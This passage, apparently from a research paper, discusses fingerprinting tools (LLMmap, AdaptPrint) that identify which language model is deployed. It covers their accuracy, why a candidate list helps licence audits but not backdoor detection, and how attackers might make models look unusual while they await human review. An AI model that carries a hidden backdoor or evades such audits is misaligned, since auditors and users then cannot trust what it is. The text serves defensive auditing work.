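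Naming a model's family or a few candidates is sometimes better than giving no answer. When LLMmap misidentified a newer model whose family was already in its database, it usually named a relative of the right one. AdaptPrint had the right model among its top three candidates 90.3% of the time. If all three have the same licence terms, an auditor checking for licence violations doesn't need to know which one it is. A list of candidates doesn't help an auditor looking for backdoors, because the only possible answers are "backdoor" and "no backdoor", and listing both rules out neither.

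A system that refers a model to a person for review also needs a rule for how to treat the model until the review is finished. If an online store sells such models in the meantime, attackers benefit from making theirs look unusual, but withholding them delays honest developers of new designs.
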